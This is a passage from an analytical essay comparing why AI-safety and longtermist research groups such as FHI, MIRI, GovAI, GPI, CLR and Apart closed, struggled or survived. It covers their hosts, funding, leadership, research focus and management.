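An independent group also has to manage its own conflicts of interest. GovAI first announced that Dafoe would continue as a co-leader while working at DeepMind. A reader asked how GovAI could study the regulation of AI companies if an employee of one helped run it. GovAI answered that people with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of the relevant decisions, and it later published a policy. By the relaunch, Dafoe had become president, an advisory role, and Ben Garfinkel was in charge. Oxford's refusal to allow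 both jobs may have been annoying, but it would have prevented this conflict.

A shortage of money can also threaten an institute. In 2025, Apart Research, which runs hackathons and helps newcomers start research on AI safety, tried to raise $954,800 in 21 days to pay for eight full-time staff and other costs for about a year. It warned that it might otherwise have to disband a team it had built over two and a half years.

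Apart had been confident of getting a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, the same fund that kept Demski waiting. The person handling its application ranked it second among those they were assessing, but the fund was too short of money to make a grant of that size. Unlike FHI, which had money but lacked permission to spend it, Apart could hire without anyone's permission but could not pay its staff for long. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), another small group, aims to keep 12 months of reserves. Reserves like that would have given Apart time to look for another donor.

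### Relying on one or two leaders

A leader may be the only person the donors trust or the host university will talk to. If that person leaves, the group can lose its money or its place in the university.

In 2021, GovAI lost its founding director and its university at the same time, which should have put it in great danger. But the staff already knew their new leader, Garfinkel, who had been with the group since Yale and had headed the AI governance team at FHI. One of the first jobs GovAI advertised was for a chief of staff, who would take over important responsibilities from the director. FHI's senior staff had discussed dividing Bostrom's work in a similar way, but it never happened.

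The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) also changed leaders smoothly. Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then its interim director, stayed on as a researcher, according to CSER's *New CSER Director Prof Matthew Connelly*. The new director, Connelly, was a historian at Columbia University who had co-directed a social science institute there for seven years. Bostrom, by contrast, was a postdoctoral fellow when he founded FHI and had to learn management as the institute grew.

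CLR works on preventing advanced AI from causing suffering on an enormous scale. Its executive director, Jesse Clifton, stepped down in January 2025. Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor took over, and Taylor left in August. The research continued under Cook and a colleague, but CLR cut back its community-building and planned to hire a coordinator for that work in 2026. In a group that small, an activity may depend on one or two people even if the organisation does not.

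GPI's founding director, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, handed over to Eva Vivalt, an economist at the University of Toronto. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt expected "a very busy few years" of running the institute while also studying guaranteed incomes in the US. About two years after arriving, Vivalt resigned for personal reasons, and Adam Bales became acting director. CLR lost two leaders in one year and carried on, so turnover alone may not explain GPI's closure.

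The Long-Term Future Fund closed because its managers decided to step back. In *Closing the LTFF, spending down funds, and a new AI fund*, they explained that donors had trusted them in particular to use the money as intended, so they thought it right to close the fund.

A research group can often replace a leader who leaves, especially if the successor already works there. FHI could not replace Bostrom in 2023 because Oxford had suspended him without removing him, so he could not do the job and nobody else could take it over. At MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky stayed but changed their minds, and a succession plan would not have protected the agent-foundations team from that.

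### Relying on one theory of what work is useful

MIRI's leaders supported agent foundations because they thought it might lead to a way of making superintelligence safe in time. Once they stopped expecting this, they had little reason to keep paying for any of it, however good the individual papers were. A group with several unrelated reasons for its work can drop one project and keep the others.

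Around 2010, FHI shifted its focus away from the ethics of cognitive enhancement. It had published a great deal on the subject, and other academics were still interested, but its researchers concluded that the subject would probably matter less over the coming years than AI and global catastrophes. Sandberg and a few others continued some of the old research.

In a broader sense, FHI may have relied on one theory as well. Sandberg suggests in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* that its staff came to share a view of the world and its future that needed to be challenged more constantly. That is a serious criticism of a research institute, since people who share an assumption are unlikely to notice that it is wrong. But there is no sign that this shared view contributed to the closure, and the Faculty's complaints were about other things.

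CLR divides its research between two main questions. One is why AI models that learn a narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes become malicious in general. The other is how AI systems with conflicting aims could bargain without disaster. For instance, they might agree beforehand to settle disputes in a less destructive way, provided this left none of them worse off. If one line of research proved hopeless, CLR could still pursue the other. But both depend on the view that preventing extreme suffering is especially important, and a donor who gave up that view might stop funding both.

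GPI began with longtermism and general questions about setting priorities, and later broadened its work with a few appointments in AI and psychology. This would have protected it against the failure of one line of research, but not against a loss of funding or support from its host.

### Work that outsiders find hard to judge

Hosts and donors who cannot judge a group's work have to take it on trust. If they lose that trust, the group has little evidence to win it back. The Faculty's philosophers could not easily assess FHI's biosecurity research, and nobody outside MIRI could assess the software it kept secret.

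GPI should have been much safer. It published papers in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, among the most respected journals in philosophy. It held 20 academic workshops and ran a lecture series named after Derek Parfit, one of Oxford's most eminent moral philosophers. GPI started in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. By late 2021 it had 15 full-time researchers, according to its own summary of the year.

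Even so, GPI lasted only seven and a half years, less than half as long as FHI. Its closing notice gives no reason. Funding had become harder to find before it closed, although the institute had several funders. After an earlier grant in February 2023, Open Philanthropy had recommended two more, totaling almost £2.4 million, for its operating costs. The changes of director may have contributed, or the Faculty may have wanted the space and administrative time back.

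GPI closed 15 months after FHI, so the fact that it outlasted FHI is now much weaker evidence that the Faculty objected mainly to unconventional work. GPI may have been on good terms with the Faculty to the end, but respectable publications were not enough to keep it open.

They may do more for the researchers than for the institute. GPI ran a programme for people who wanted to do a doctorate in economics, and its alumni went to universities including MIT, Stanford and Chicago. Those students always intended to leave, so comparing them with Demski, who lost a long-term job, would be unfair. But a philosopher with a paper in *Ethics* can apply to philosophy departments around the world, while very few employers are looking for someone who works on tiling.

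Groups that train people can also make their work easier to judge by reporting what their trainees go on to do. GovAI reports that about 60% of its former fellows have longer-term jobs in AI governance a year after the fellowship. Apart had similar evidence, including a list of participants who had gone on to jobs at AI companies. It found that donors cared more than it expected about participants' personal stories, and thought it should have put more of them in its grant applications. But the fund that rejected Apart already thought highly of it, and more persuasive evidence would have been little use if the fund had no money to give.

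CLR keeps much of its strategic research private, but it also publishes experiments on AI models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have done follow-up work on those experiments. Outsiders who can check some of a group's research may be more willing to trust the rest. MIRI had a similar mixture after 2018, when its agent-foundations team published and its engineers mostly did not, but MIRI's own leaders eventually lost faith in both lines of research.

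### Growing without enough management

FHI began with a director and three researchers. A group of four has only six pairs of people who might need to talk to each other, but a group of 40 has 780. At that size, people can no longer find out everything by chatting over lunch, so somebody has to decide who needs to know what.

FHI's researchers shared ideas partly through whiteboards. Sandberg often learned about a new idea by seeing it on the main board, without a meeting or an email, and he thought of the boards as the institute's shared memory. The boards worked well for research, but they didn't help with administrative work such as contracts and travel forms.

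Growth also changed FHI's relations with its neighbours. Sandberg compares Oxford to a coral reef where colourful fish hide in small holes, and FHI to a fish that outgrew its hole. It could stay and risk attracting predators, or enlarge the hole and upset the other fish. He concludes that a growing institute has to adapt its outside relationships as well as its internal organisation.

GovAI reached the same size with much more administrative support. Its report for 2025 lists a new director of operations and 11 other new operations staff, including two hiring specialists and a lawyer. GovAI expects that this team could support up to 30 more staff over the coming years. FHI would have needed to expand its administration similarly before the freeze, when it was busy hiring researchers.

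GovAI's growth has risks too, because its costs nearly doubled in a year and it will need donors willing to keep covering them. Even good managers who foresee a shortfall can't ensure that a foundation renews its grant.

### The groups side by side

The entries in this table are judgements, and people who know the groups well might dispute some of them.

| Group | Needed a host | Relied on one or two leaders | Relied on one theory | Work hard to judge | Outgrew its management | What happened |
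|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Closed in 2024 |
| MIRI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No clear sign | Gave up most technical research in 2024 |
| GovAI | Until 2021 | At first | No | Partly | No | Left Oxford and had 40 staff by the end of 2025 |
| GPI | Yes | No clear sign | No | No | No clear sign | Closed in 2025 |
| CSER | Yes | No | No | Partly | No clear sign | Recruited a director from outside in 2023 |
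| CLR | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No clear sign | Lost two leaders in 2025 but continued its research |
| Apart | Fiscal sponsor | No clear sign | No | Partly | Possibly | Made an emergency appeal in 2025 |

No single weakness separates the groups that closed from the others. Of the four groups that have had a university host, two closed, GovAI left its host, and CSER appointed a new director. FHI and MIRI have the most weaknesses, which suggests that weaknesses are more dangerous in combination. They certainly made each other worse at FHI, where dependence on Bostrom did so much damage in 2023 because the institute also depended on Oxford.

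But people have looked more thoroughly for weaknesses at FHI and MIRI than at the other groups. A journalist interviewed FHI's former staff for a long magazine article, and several of MIRI's researchers publicly discussed their disappointments. Nobody has written a comparable account of GPI, so it may look healthier in the table than it was.

Seven cases are very few for testing five explanations. Even if every entry were a yes or no, there would be 32 possible combinations of weaknesses, and most would have no example. These groups are also well known, usually because they did something impressive or got into trouble, so the comparison is likely to miss small groups that closed early and groups that have run quietly for decades.

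This can easily make a harmless feature look dangerous. Suppose 80% of the research groups that close had relied on a single leader. That would not be evidence that relying on one is risky if 80% of the surviving groups did too. A proper test would start with every group founded in a certain period, including the forgotten ones, and record each group's features before anyone knew how it would turn out. The seven cases can refute a sweeping claim, such as that conventional publications keep an institute safe, but they cannot show how much any of the weaknesses raises the risk of closure.

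### Should institutes last?

Sandberg thinks an institute can succeed without lasting. He has watched several organisations and movements rise and decline, and thinks even successful ones eventually become something else, fade away, or become "stable but useless". In his account, enthusiasts start them, then people who mostly want to belong to something fashionable join and gradually push the enthusiasts out. He was glad that FHI had not reached this stage. A friend of his suggested that every organisation should close after 20 years and that people should restart it if they still needed it. FHI would have reached that limit in 2025.

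This argument fits FHI quite well, because the institute always meant to hand its subjects over to other people. Häggström (2024) hoped that FHI's ideas would continue to flourish at CSER, the Future of Life Institute, GPI and the new Mimir Center in Stockholm. GPI also handed over some of its work before it closed. In its last years, researchers at other universities did most of the economics and psychology that it supported with ideas and workshops. Once several institutions work on a subject, the first institute to study it may no longer be the best use of people and money.

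However, Sandberg also thought that FHI had closed before its time and could have achieved far more. He was saying only that it is worse for an institute to continue for decades with no purpose except its own survival than to close too early.

Sandberg also borrows an argument from ecology. A species that lives in several separate places can survive a disaster in one of them, because animals from the others can move in later. He hopes for many institutes that share FHI's interests but do not think alike, so that they could correct each other's mistakes and the field would survive if one of them closed.

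Sandberg's argument works only if the institutes do not all fail for the same reason. Suppose there are five, each with a 10% chance of closing in a given year. If their troubles are unrelated, the chance that all five close is one in 100,000. If they all depend on one donor, who has a 10% chance of withdrawing, the chance is one in ten. The real institutes also have other funders, but Open Philanthropy has funded FHI, MIRI, GovAI, GPI and Apart, so they are less independent than the argument requires.

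Bourgon is ready to "ditch" mistaken plans, which is another way to keep an institute from outliving its purpose. This makes a 20-year limit seem unnecessary, because MIRI can drop a strategy without closing.

If the abandoned work still has value, someone else has to continue it. By 2024 several other organizations were studying FHI's subjects, but no comparable organization outside MIRI was working on agent foundations.

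An orderly ending also helps. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund discussed what to do with its remaining money, and a new fund with similar aims was already open for applications. GPI left its research agendas and papers online for others to use. FHI's staff, by contrast, spent more than three years under a freeze without knowing whether it would be lifted. If Oxford had told them in 2020 that the institute would close in 2024, they might have followed GovAI out of the university while they still had most of their colleagues.
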